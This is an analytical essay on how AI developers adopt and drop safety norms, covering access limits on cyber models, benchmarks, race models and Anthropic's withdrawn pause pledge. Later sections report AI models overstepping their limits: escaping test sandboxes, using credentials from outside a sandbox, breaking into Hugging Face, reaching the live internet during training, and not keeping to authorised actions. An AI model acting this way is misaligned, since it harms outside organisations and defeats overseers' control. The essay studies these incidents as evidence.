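For a few weeks in the summer, the government rather than the companies set the limits on access. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that complying required it to disable both models for every customer (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

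Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the Trump administration had approved. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that OpenAI did so at the administration's request, and that OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders.

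The pressure then eased. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its customers on 1 July. A week later, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the limits on OpenAI's model had ended. Both companies opened their general-purpose models as soon as they could, as one would expect of firms when coercion ends and nobody inside them wants to keep the practice.

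By contrast, Anthropic kept restricting Mythos 5, and in September OpenAI placed new limits on Astra's cyber abilities. The companies therefore seem to have had their own reasons for these narrower restrictions.

The government had not withdrawn completely, which complicates the comparison. On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating who could use future models (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Even so, a company that had just seen a rival lose two products overnight had good reason to be cautious about its next release.

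Access to the cyber models widened during the rest of the year. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had already announced about 150 more partners in June. In October the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals, and from November its business customers could use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the vetting program. On 30 November it announced access for verified defenders in the American public sector.

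The public version became less restrictive too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. By December, the usual practice was to release a strong model widely and restrict certain uses of it, rather than withhold the whole model as Anthropic had done in April.

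### Developers that publish their weights

DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. A developer that does this can't check who is using the model, monitor what they do with it or cut them off. Users who run their own copy avoid any filter on the developer's servers, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

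Such a developer can still test a model before publishing it, delay publication or keep its strongest cyber model private. Google does something similar by publishing the weights of its Gemma models but restricting its cyber models. A company could therefore publish most of its models and still run a vetting program for a few.

Open-weight developers do not run such programs, but this is weak evidence that they reject the norm. Vetting users makes no sense for a model that anyone can download, and many of these developers may not yet have had a model with skills like those of Mythos. A better test will come when one of them finds such skills in its own model and has to decide whether to publish the weights.

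That test may come soon, because in June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that some might release them without safeguards. Restricted access gives defenders a head start, but its length depends on when other developers release comparable models.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program that lets a model work on a software project. The model reads the files, edits them, runs the code, looks at any errors and tries again. With an ordinary chatbot, the programmer has to copy code back and forth.

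Most of the large developers now sell one. The start-up Cognition announced an early example, Devin, in March 2024, and the model developers followed:

| Developer | Coding agent | First release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Codex | April 2025 |
| Google | Gemini CLI, then Antigravity | June and November 2025 |
| Meta | Muse Code | 2026 |

Customers clearly wanted coding agents. Anthropic said Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025, six months after its general release. No law requires developers to offer such agents, and no government set a deadline for them, whereas the hosts of the Seoul summit set one for safety frameworks. Competition is therefore the natural first explanation, but it could have worked in several ways.

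OpenAI released the first Codex tool less than two months after Anthropic previewed Claude Code, and had probably begun work on it before the preview. Claude Code had little commercial success by then, so OpenAI can't have been copying that. A common cause fits better, since models had recently become reliable enough to carry out long series of steps, and products such as Devin had already drawn attention to coding agents.

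Meta entered after a year in which agents had visibly made money. Its timing is consistent with both outcome imitation and fear of losing programmers to rivals, and the date alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

There is much less evidence that any developer went out of business because it was slow to release a coding agent. No major developer is known to have closed for this reason, so coding agents spread because existing companies added them. Selection may have affected revenue more than survival, if developers with good agents took customers from the others. Showing this would require records of what programmers spent with each company before and after it launched an agent, which companies don't publish.

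Meta would be a poor test of what a company loses by waiting, because it earns most of its money from advertising. A company that earns most of its money by selling access to its models would be a better test, but even such a company can reach programmers without its own agent. In 2025, DeepSeek had no agent of its own but published instructions for using its model inside Claude Code.

Developers can also use coding agents themselves. According to Digital Trends, Google said that Argon had increased the code that agents submitted internally by more than 35% and reduced the number of changes engineers had to undo by nearly a third. These are Google's own figures, but gains like these might lead a developer to build an agent before it knew how many customers would pay for it. Any company with many programmers has the same reason to build one, so this is another common cause.

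The best explanation for coding agents is that organizations adapted to a market opened by new technology, though imitation was probably more important for latecomers. Competitive selection has little support so far.

### Shared benchmarks

When developers announce a model, they usually publish its scores alongside those of rival models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 14 benchmarks. It gives scores for both OpenAI's and Google's models on seven of them, for OpenAI's alone on four and for neither on three.

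Unlike most practices that firms copy, a benchmark becomes more useful as more firms use it. If only one developer reports a score, customers can't compare it with anything. A developer therefore has a reason to use a popular benchmark even if it thinks another is better. This resembles frequency imitation, except that the developer may be quite certain of what it gains.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a standard benchmark can decline. It consists of 500 real programming problems, each with tests that check whether a model's solution works. OpenAI released it in 2024 after paying programmers to remove bad problems from an older set, and companies soon regularly included it in their launch announcements.

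In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew its support for that one too.

Anthropic did not follow immediately. Mythos Preview's results in April still included a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models. By November, Anthropic's table for Mythos 5.2 left out both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and used other coding tests.

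If Anthropic had simply copied OpenAI, it would probably have dropped SWE-bench Verified sooner. A score of 93.9% also leaves little room to show that the next model is better, especially when some of the remaining problems are faulty. The leading developers all face this limit at about the same time, so they might drop a benchmark together without influencing each other.

Cybersecurity benchmarks are becoming less useful in the same way. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the material had been in the model's training data, so it built a private version with 20 more recently disclosed flaws. A private test is harder to contaminate, but outsiders can't use it to compare Astra with a rival's model. As public benchmarks become less useful, developers' launch reports may therefore become less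 alike.

Customers still want comparisons, and developers still provide some. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on the public benchmark CyberGym at launch, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SiliconANGLE. Competition explains why developers publish such scores, but they use the same benchmarks more because they need a common standard.

### Shared testers and shared weaknesses

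Developers also use the same outside testers. The security company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, has tested how well models can hack for several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its CyScenarioBench is one of the 14 benchmarks in Anthropic's table, which gives scores for both companies' models.

Few firms have the skill to test the strongest models, and developers hesitate to show unreleased models to unfamiliar firms. A tester that has already worked for one leading developer therefore appeals to others. A developer that hires a rival's tester may be relying on the rival's judgment, which would be imitation, or hoping that a familiar name will reassure customers and regulators. But it may also have had few other testers to choose from.

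In 2026 both Meta and Google had incidents during tests that involved Irregular. Neither company had to copy the other to be exposed to such incidents. Suppose a testing firm builds a practice network for models to attack but accidentally leaves it connected to the internet. If four developers test their models on it, all four have the same weakness. Each can truthfully report an independent outside test, and a survey of their safety policies would not reveal the problem.

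Having several developers is useful partly because they make different mistakes, and a shared supplier can instead give them all the same weakness. But a shared supplier that discovers a fault can correct it for all its clients at once.

Two incidents involving the same firm don't prove that its methods caused both, because models from different developers can misbehave in similar ways. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. In an OpenAI test with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did.

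A researcher could separate the two explanations by running the same model in test environments from different suppliers. If the model escaped only one supplier's environments, the cause would probably be how that supplier built them, but if it escaped all of them, the cause would more likely be the model's behavior.

Developers can also share government testers, though they may be free to refuse them. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. But the institute and METR both tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Outside testing by the same few bodies is thus a common practice that a developer can suspend for one model and resume for the next.

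### Which explanation fits which practice

Competition best explains why developers sell coding agents and publish benchmark scores, although it worked mainly by changing what existing firms did. A shared technical situation explains why they began to restrict cyber abilities and why they stop using benchmarks that their models have nearly solved. Institutional pressure is clearest in the American government's brief limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It probably also influenced the design of the vetting programs and the choice of testers, but there is less evidence for that.

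These causes can also replace each other over time. If many developers can soon match Mythos, restricting access will protect the public less and cost more in lost sales. A developer that restricts access only because of the technical danger should then relax its restrictions, but one that has come to see vetting as part of responsible practice, or whose government requires it, may keep them.

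## What each mechanism implies for the life of a norm

Vetting the users of a dangerous model costs a developer staff time and lost sales. If rivals that skip it grow faster, the practice may die out without anyone deciding that it was a bad idea. The same worry applies to any safety norm, a practice meant to reduce harm from AI that people expect developers to follow whether or not a law requires it. Spelled out, the argument runs:

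1. Keeping the norm costs a firm money or time.
2. The cost makes the firm grow more slowly than firms that ignore the norm.
3. The firms that grow fastest shape the industry.
4. Nothing offsets the cost.
5. The norm therefore erodes.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a version of this argument mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

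A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Gain and loss balance when

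s = µ / (en)

If µ is at least as large as en, teams choose complete safety.

Teams behave differently when they know more. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its own safety to stay ahead. With µ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
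| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity would reduce the 60% to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team lowers its precautions a little in response to the others, and no team goes out of business. This is adaptation to competition rather than selection. The fact that hardly any leading AI developer has closed is therefore not very reassuring, because precautions can fall at every firm without any of them closing.

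### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies selection to the AI systems themselves. He argues that they meet the conditions for selection because developers offer many models, build new ones from old ones, and imitate those that sell.

If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, the second agent has all the first one's options and a few more. Hendrycks expects agents like the second to perform better, and companies that insist on the stricter kind to fall behind their competitors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and counts as "selfish" any trait that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. An AI that helps people build smarter but less understandable AIs would be selfish in this sense, whatever its intentions.

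Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, and as evidence he compares IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, with later systems. People could inspect Deep Blue's rules. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, was far more versatile but much harder to understand, and large language models have abilities their developers did not foresee. Hendrycks accepts that companies have some economic reasons to make models safer, but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them.

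This history shows that developers will give up a safety property for better performance. It is weaker evidence about norms, because no group of firms kept their programs transparent as a precaution and then lost to less careful rivals. Deep Blue was transparent because of how people built chess programs at the time, and it could only play chess.

### Where the argument can fail

Some safety precautions make commercial sense. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, one commenter suggested that developers will need to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world. A coding agent that deletes its customers' files won't sell, so its developer has a strong commercial reason to test for that. This argument is much weaker for harms that fall on outsiders, because a developer that stops a model from helping with biological weapons protects millions of people who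 will never be its customers.

Even if a norm puts firms at a disadvantage, the effect may be too small to matter. Suppose a norm reduces a firm's growth by two percentage points a year and the firms are otherwise identical. If half of them keep the norm at the start, their share will take about 35 years to fall to a third. One unusually good product could easily make up for the slower growth. In the race model, too, teams choose complete safety when skill matters enough. But if a lead of a few weeks is very valuable, even a short delay for testing could determine which firm wins.

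The fastest-growing firms also probably do not always shape the industry. METR, for example, sells no models but helped shape the safety frameworks of much larger companies. In the race model only the winner's precautions count, but in a market where several developers reach similar abilities within months of each other, the outcome depends on more than one developer's precautions. Even a norm that 90% of firms keep may not prevent a disaster if one careless developer is enough to cause it.

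The claim that nothing offsets the cost is the weakest part of the argument. Customers, employees and governments can all reward a firm for keeping a norm or punish it for abandoning it. Hendrycks himself writes that unprecedented coordination could thwart selection. A simple model can clarify when these rewards and penalties exceed the cost.

### A threshold for survival

Let p be the share of firms that keep a norm. Keeping the norm lowers a firm's yearly growth rate by c but brings a legitimacy benefit b(p). This benefit rises with p, much as legitimacy rises with the number of organizations in the density-dependence model.

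If firms that ignore the norm multiply at rate g, firms that keep it multiply at g − c + b(p). The average for all firms is g + p(b(p) − c). The keepers' rate therefore exceeds the average by (1 − p)(b(p) − c), and multiplying this by their current share gives the replicator equation:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(b(p) − c)

The norm spreads when b(p) is greater than c and erodes when it is smaller. If the benefit rises in a straight line, so that b(p) = Bp, the two are equal at a threshold share of

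p* = c / B

As an illustration with invented numbers, let c be 0.2 and B be 0.5. The norm costs a firm 20 percentage points of growth a year, and the benefit would be 50 points if every firm kept it. The threshold is then 40%. If 30% of firms keep the norm, the benefit is 15 points, which is 5 too few. If 50% keep it, the benefit is 25 points, which is 5 more than the cost. The share of firms that keep the norm changes as follows:

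| Year | Starting at 30% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 24% | 59% |
| 10 | 16% | 73% |
| 15 | 8% | 88% |
| 20 | 4% | 96% |

The two industries have the same costs and benefits and end up almost opposite. In the second one, selection protects a costly safety norm.

The equation also describes firms that never fail but switch to whatever they see working better, at a rate proportional to the difference in growth. A good fit to data therefore couldn't show whether selection or imitation was responsible.

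The result depends heavily on assuming that the benefit rises with p. A norm might instead help a firm most when few others keep it, because cautious customers have few other firms to choose from. If the benefit were 0.5 × (1 − p), the share would settle at 60% from any starting point between 0 and 100%. Careful and careless firms would coexist, much as small breweries survived at the edges of the mass market.

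### Law, customers and staff

Suppose a government now penalizes firms that ignore the norm, and the expected penalty slows their growth by f. The norm spreads if b(p) + f is greater than c, so the threshold falls to (c − f) / B. With f at 0.1, it falls from 40% to 20%. The industry that started at 30% is now above the threshold, so the norm begins to spread.

In this example the share reaches 40% after a little more than six years. The norm would start to erode again if the government repealed the law after five years, but would keep spreading if the repeal came after seven. A temporary law can therefore have a permanent effect if enough firms comply before it ends, and if outsiders come to expect what most firms do.

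Customers who pay more for careful work, or engineers who prefer to work for careful firms, would lower the threshold in the same way. But if investors reward the developer that releases first, f becomes negative and the norm needs more supporters to survive.

A norm that rests on coercion alone lasts only while the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the cost of complying. Suppose a testing rule costs a developer $10 million a year and the fine for ignoring it is $50 million. If the regulator catches one violator in ten each year, the expected fine is only $5 million, and a firm that considers only the money will ignore the rule. To make complying less expensive than ignoring the rule, the regulator would have to catch more than one violator in five.

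Such a norm can also weaken without any change in the law. When the main cost of a safety test is a month of lost sales, that cost rises as the firm's sales grow, but the fine stays the same, so a fine that deterred a start-up may do little to deter the same firm five years later.

### When firms stop following each other

Permanent employment in Japan is the best-documented example of a norm that firms abandoned by following one another, though copying was never the only reason they kept it. Japanese firms began to promise long-term jobs in the early 1920s, when skilled workers were scarce, and extended the practice after the Second World War to settle severe labor unrest. By the 1980s nearly all large firms promised permanent employment to the men they hired directly from school or college.

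*Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan* (Ahmadjian and Robinson, 2001) followed 1,638 listed companies in 18 industries from 1990 to 1997. It counted a company as downsizing if it reduced its workforce by at least 5% in a year. The share of companies that downsized rose from 5.9% in 1990 to 24% in 1997, and by then more than half had done so at least once.

Weak profits and falling sales growth made companies more likely to cut staff. But older companies, high-wage companies and those that graduates ranked as attractive employers held out longer. So did large companies, after the analysis allowed for the effect of other companies' cuts. These companies had more to lose from bad publicity or from their remaining employees' distrust. They became much less reluctant as downsizing spread, which Ahmadjian and Robinson call "safety in numbers".

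In 1993 the electronics company Pioneer told 35 senior employees to choose between retirement and dismissal. Newspapers reported this as a sign that permanent employment was ending. Several weeks later Pioneer withdrew the plan, allegedly because of the publicity and pressure from its union. When other companies made similar announcements a few years later, they attracted little notice.

Selection can't explain the spread of downsizing. Only 32 companies left the sample, nearly all through mergers, acquisitions or delisting rather than bankruptcy. Ahmadjian and Robinson also doubt that companies cut staff to look legitimate, since the public and the government still disapproved. Downsizing remained closely tied to poor results, whereas a fashion should have spread to successful companies too. Other companies' cuts mattered because they reduced the penalty for breaking the norm. In the threshold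 model, the benefit b(p) likewise falls when fewer firms keep the norm.

When Ahmadjian and Robinson counted only cuts of 10% or more, most of the evidence for safety in numbers was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that cuts this large were still rare enough to stand out. They controlled for economic growth and for a general trend over time, but an unmeasured change in managers' beliefs could have influenced many companies at once.

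The norm's decline can also be exaggerated. A company could cut its workforce by 5% without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer graduates or moving people to affiliated firms. *Race to the Bottom?* argues that the lifetime employment system remained intact and that Japanese companies did not behave as those predicting a race to the bottom had expected. Job retention rates also did not fall greatly after the boom of the late 1980s ended. Companies probably became freer to shrink while still trying to protect their core employees.

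Visibility makes a firm do what its most important audience wants, so a famous firm is not always the last to abandon good treatment of its workers. Earlier research that Ahmadjian and Robinson cite found that larger firms in the United States were more likely to downsize, apparently because shareholders were watching them and wanted cuts. In Japan, companies with more foreign ownership were also quicker to downsize. The largest AI developers may be the last to drop a safety norm if they answer mainly to a worried public, but the first if they answer mainly to impatient investors.

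Firms abandon copied norms at different speeds. A firm that copied a practice because it was unsure what works may drop it as soon as a rival reports bad results. A firm that copied it for fear of criticism will wait until several others have dropped it, which took years in Japan.

### Norms that depend on people

A professional norm reaches a firm through the people the firm hires, so it can weaken when they leave. Suppose one in five of a developer's safety engineers leaves each year, and none of the replacements shares their view of proper testing. After five years, only about a third of the original engineers remain to defend it. Turnover makes no difference if universities and other firms train the replacements in the same view.

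To study how norms survive such turnover, psychologists have used an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. People can't measure the movement, so they rely on what others report. *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* describes an experiment, published by Jacobs and Campbell in 1961, in which the experimenters' collaborators gave exaggerated estimates of how far the light moved. The experimenters then replaced the collaborators one at a time with people unaware of the plan. The exaggeration outlasted the last collaborator by several rounds of replacements but gradually faded.

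Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, tested whether such a norm would last longer in a more official setting. Some participants heard the earlier estimates from what seemed to be just another person. Others understood that they were in a model organization, and in a third version the person giving the estimates also held a titled office. The more official the setting, the more faithfully participants passed the estimates on to newcomers, the better they maintained them, and the more they resisted attempts to change them.

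This suggests that a developer can make a safety norm last longer by attaching it to a position. A respected researcher who blocks unsafe releases takes her influence with her when she leaves, but a formal safety officer's powers pass to the next person in the job. In a later review, Zucker (1987) included this in the definition of an institution as a rule-like pattern of action embedded in formal structures that do not depend on particular people.

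The laboratory evidence is limited because the participants lost nothing by following the norm, and their main motives were to do well in front of others and to reduce their uncertainty. In a firm, an office may preserve a norm through changes of staff, but its holder still needs a budget, and the firm can abolish the post.

### How institutions decay

In *The Antecedents of Deinstitutionalization* (1992), Christine Oliver described more generally how established practices lose influence. She distinguished three kinds of pressure, each of which can come from inside or outside an organization.

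Political pressure arises when the people who benefit from a practice lose power, or when poor results strengthen its critics. At an AI developer, this might happen if a commercial executive took over release decisions from the head of safety. Functional pressure arises when a practice stops being useful or becomes too expensive, as permanent employment did for many Japanese firms during the recession. Social pressure arises when people stop sharing the beliefs that supported a practice, for example after a merger or rapid staff turnover.

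Oliver argued that inertia slows the decline of an established practice, while entropy, the tendency of practices to decay when nobody renews them, speeds it up. A practice can end because people openly reject it or because they gradually apply it less carefully. For example, a company might publicly cancel its safety reviews, or the reviews might get a little shorter each year until nobody reads them, and they may then disappear without anyone deciding to end them.

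Her account is a good list of what to look for, but it does not predict which pressure will prevail. Measuring a norm's support separately from its survival helps avoid circular reasoning. Zucker warned that earlier institutional theories had been circular because they defined institutions by their persistence. If a safety norm counts as well established only because it has lasted, its being well established can't explain why it lasted.

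### Inertia and paper norms

Sometimes a norm survives mainly because removing it is too much trouble, and this structural inertia can favor safety. Suppose a developer has built a safety test into its release software, staff contracts and managers' responsibilities. Removing the test would cost $30 million and save $10 million a year, so the developer would need three years to recover the cost. If it plans only two years ahead, it will keep the test, even if it would never introduce it today.

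The protection has limits. New firms start without the test and have nothing to remove, so the share of firms that follow the norm can fall as they enter. Haveman and David also report that organizations that have often changed tend to change again, because they have learned how. Ahmadjian and Robinson similarly found that companies were more likely to downsize if they had done so before. A developer that makes one exception to its testing rules may therefore find the next exception easier.

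A norm can also outlive the practice it describes. A firm that publishes a safety policy without following it gets the benefit b(p) and avoids the cost c, so it grows faster than firms that follow theirs. In the threshold model, such firms would gradually replace the ones that comply. The share of firms with a written policy could rise to 100% while the share that follow it fell towards zero.

Inspection can prevent this if it catches enough of these firms. If outsiders catch a fraction d of them and withdraw their benefit, sincere firms do better only when d is greater than c / b(p). With the earlier numbers, outsiders would have to catch more than 80% of the insincere firms if half of all firms claimed to keep the norm, and more than 40% if all firms claimed to, because each exposed firm would then lose a larger benefit.

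Firms with something to hide therefore have a strong reason to keep inspectors out or, as *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* adds, at least to control the inspection. A firm may also refuse inspection to protect trade secrets, so one refusal proves little. But if a developer keeps the wording of its safety policy while letting outsiders check less and less of its work, it may already be following the policy less closely.

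## What happened to AI safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable if its safeguards fell behind. The promise could have been very expensive to keep, and no law required it, so it is a good test of how long a safety norm lasts. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, after two years and five months.

### The pledge to pause

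Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each level had its own rules for releasing a model and protecting it from theft. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't follow the rules for the level they were about to reach.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It described one exception, an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not count, and the company wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

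Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 kept the pledge but weakened it with a new footnote. The company "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, or was about to, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The footnote remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the pledge ended.

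### OpenAI's provision on rivals

OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* let the company relax its safeguards against a particular danger if another developer created or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that the other developer had done so and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove that they were.

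Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's provision, although its conditions were stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic could invoke its provision when a rival was only on track to reach a dangerous capability, and it had not promised to remain safer than that rival. OpenAI may have attracted more attention because it described its provision in the announcement of its new framework, while Anthropic's was in a footnote.

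OpenAI's conditions are weaker than they look. If its safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%, OpenAI could lower its own to 51% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is also easiest to meet when the rival is most careless, because people with bad intentions can already use the rival's model.

Later in 2025, Google DeepMind also allowed itself to consider how little risk its models added to what competitors' models already posed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have borrowed the idea from Anthropic. But each company could have reached it independently by asking what its own restraint would achieve if others showed none, so the order in which they adopted it is only weak evidence of imitation.

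### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would pause or delay | When it lacked the safeguards for the next level | Much the same | When it has a significant lead, or when all close competitors have strong safeguards that it can't yet match |
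| What a careless rival would change | Nothing, short of an extreme emergency | Anthropic might lower its safeguards | Anthropic does not promise to wait |
| What Anthropic must do if it makes an exception | Consult governments and make its case publicly | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation | Explain the comparison with rivals and get approval from its board and trust |

Version 3.0 narrowed Anthropic's promises to delay, which now cover only "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year. It also added regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases.

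The main reason Anthropic gave in the policy for the change was a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy because it expected the problem, before any pause had caused it to fall behind.

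In a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic also mentioned a political climate hostile to regulation. It doubted that it could provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organization RAND that described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

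Anthropic emphasized competition more in what it told journalists. Firstpost reported that it had cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

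thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that such promises from AI developers were worthless.

Anthropic's defenders can say that the policy always allowed for amendments and that the company published this one openly. It also declined the easier option of defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could claim to meet them. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company and rivals won't stop too, and in 2023 Anthropic had explicitly refused to use rivals' models as an excuse. The critics seem right that Anthropic withdrew the promise people had relied on, even though it followed its own rules for doing so.

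### Which mechanism predicted the end of the pledge

| Explanation | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive selection | Developers with the pledge shrink or close | Anthropic grew quickly |
| Adaptation to competition | Developers weaken the pledge to keep up | Anthropic gave competition as a reason |
| Coercive isomorphism | The pledge lasts only if someone enforces it | Nobody enforced it |
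| Mimetic isomorphism | The pledge is safer if rivals make and keep similar ones | Eight of twelve frameworks had conditions for halting development, but exceptions for rivals also spread |
| Normative isomorphism | The pledge lasts while safety staff and their offices defend it | The office survived but the pledge did not |

Selection explains little here, because Anthropic had hardly borne the cost of the pledge. In May 2025 it had put the safeguards for its third safety level in place at what it considered a reasonable cost, but the safeguards for the next levels looked likely to be far more expensive. In the threshold model, the expected cost of the norm had risen without any increase in its benefit.

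Coercion is consistent with the record, since Anthropic kept its framework, which state laws required large developers to publish, and dropped its pledge to pause, which no law required. But coercion doesn't explain why Anthropic made the pledge or kept it for over two years.

The normative prediction did worse than Zucker's experiments might suggest. An office can help a norm outlast the people who introduced it, but it can also give an organization an orderly way to end the norm. Anthropic created a Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023 and kept the post in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but this officer also proposes changes to the policy together with the chief executive.

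Adaptation to competition fits the evidence best. But that evidence is mostly Anthropic's own account, and a company might rather blame its rivals than admit that it promised too much.

### The pauses of 2026

Five months after the pledge ended, developers began to pause training anyway. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

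OpenAI also began to revise its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%. On 1 September OpenAI rated the model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The framework had called for stronger safeguards at that level, during development as well as before release, so the written policy may have influenced the company's decisions.

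On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. At the end of August, the company said in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

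A week after the breach, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

### Why the developers held back

Incidents are the best-supported cause. OpenAI stopped after each of its two escapes, and Anthropic paused after finding similar problems in its own tests. The measures also addressed the specific faults. OpenAI cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet and built a control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

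Incidents don't fully explain which companies paused. Meta and Google also had incidents during tests that year. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, while OpenAI's halt was still in force. The incidents may have differed in severity, or OpenAI may have been under more pressure because its agents had attacked a well-known company.

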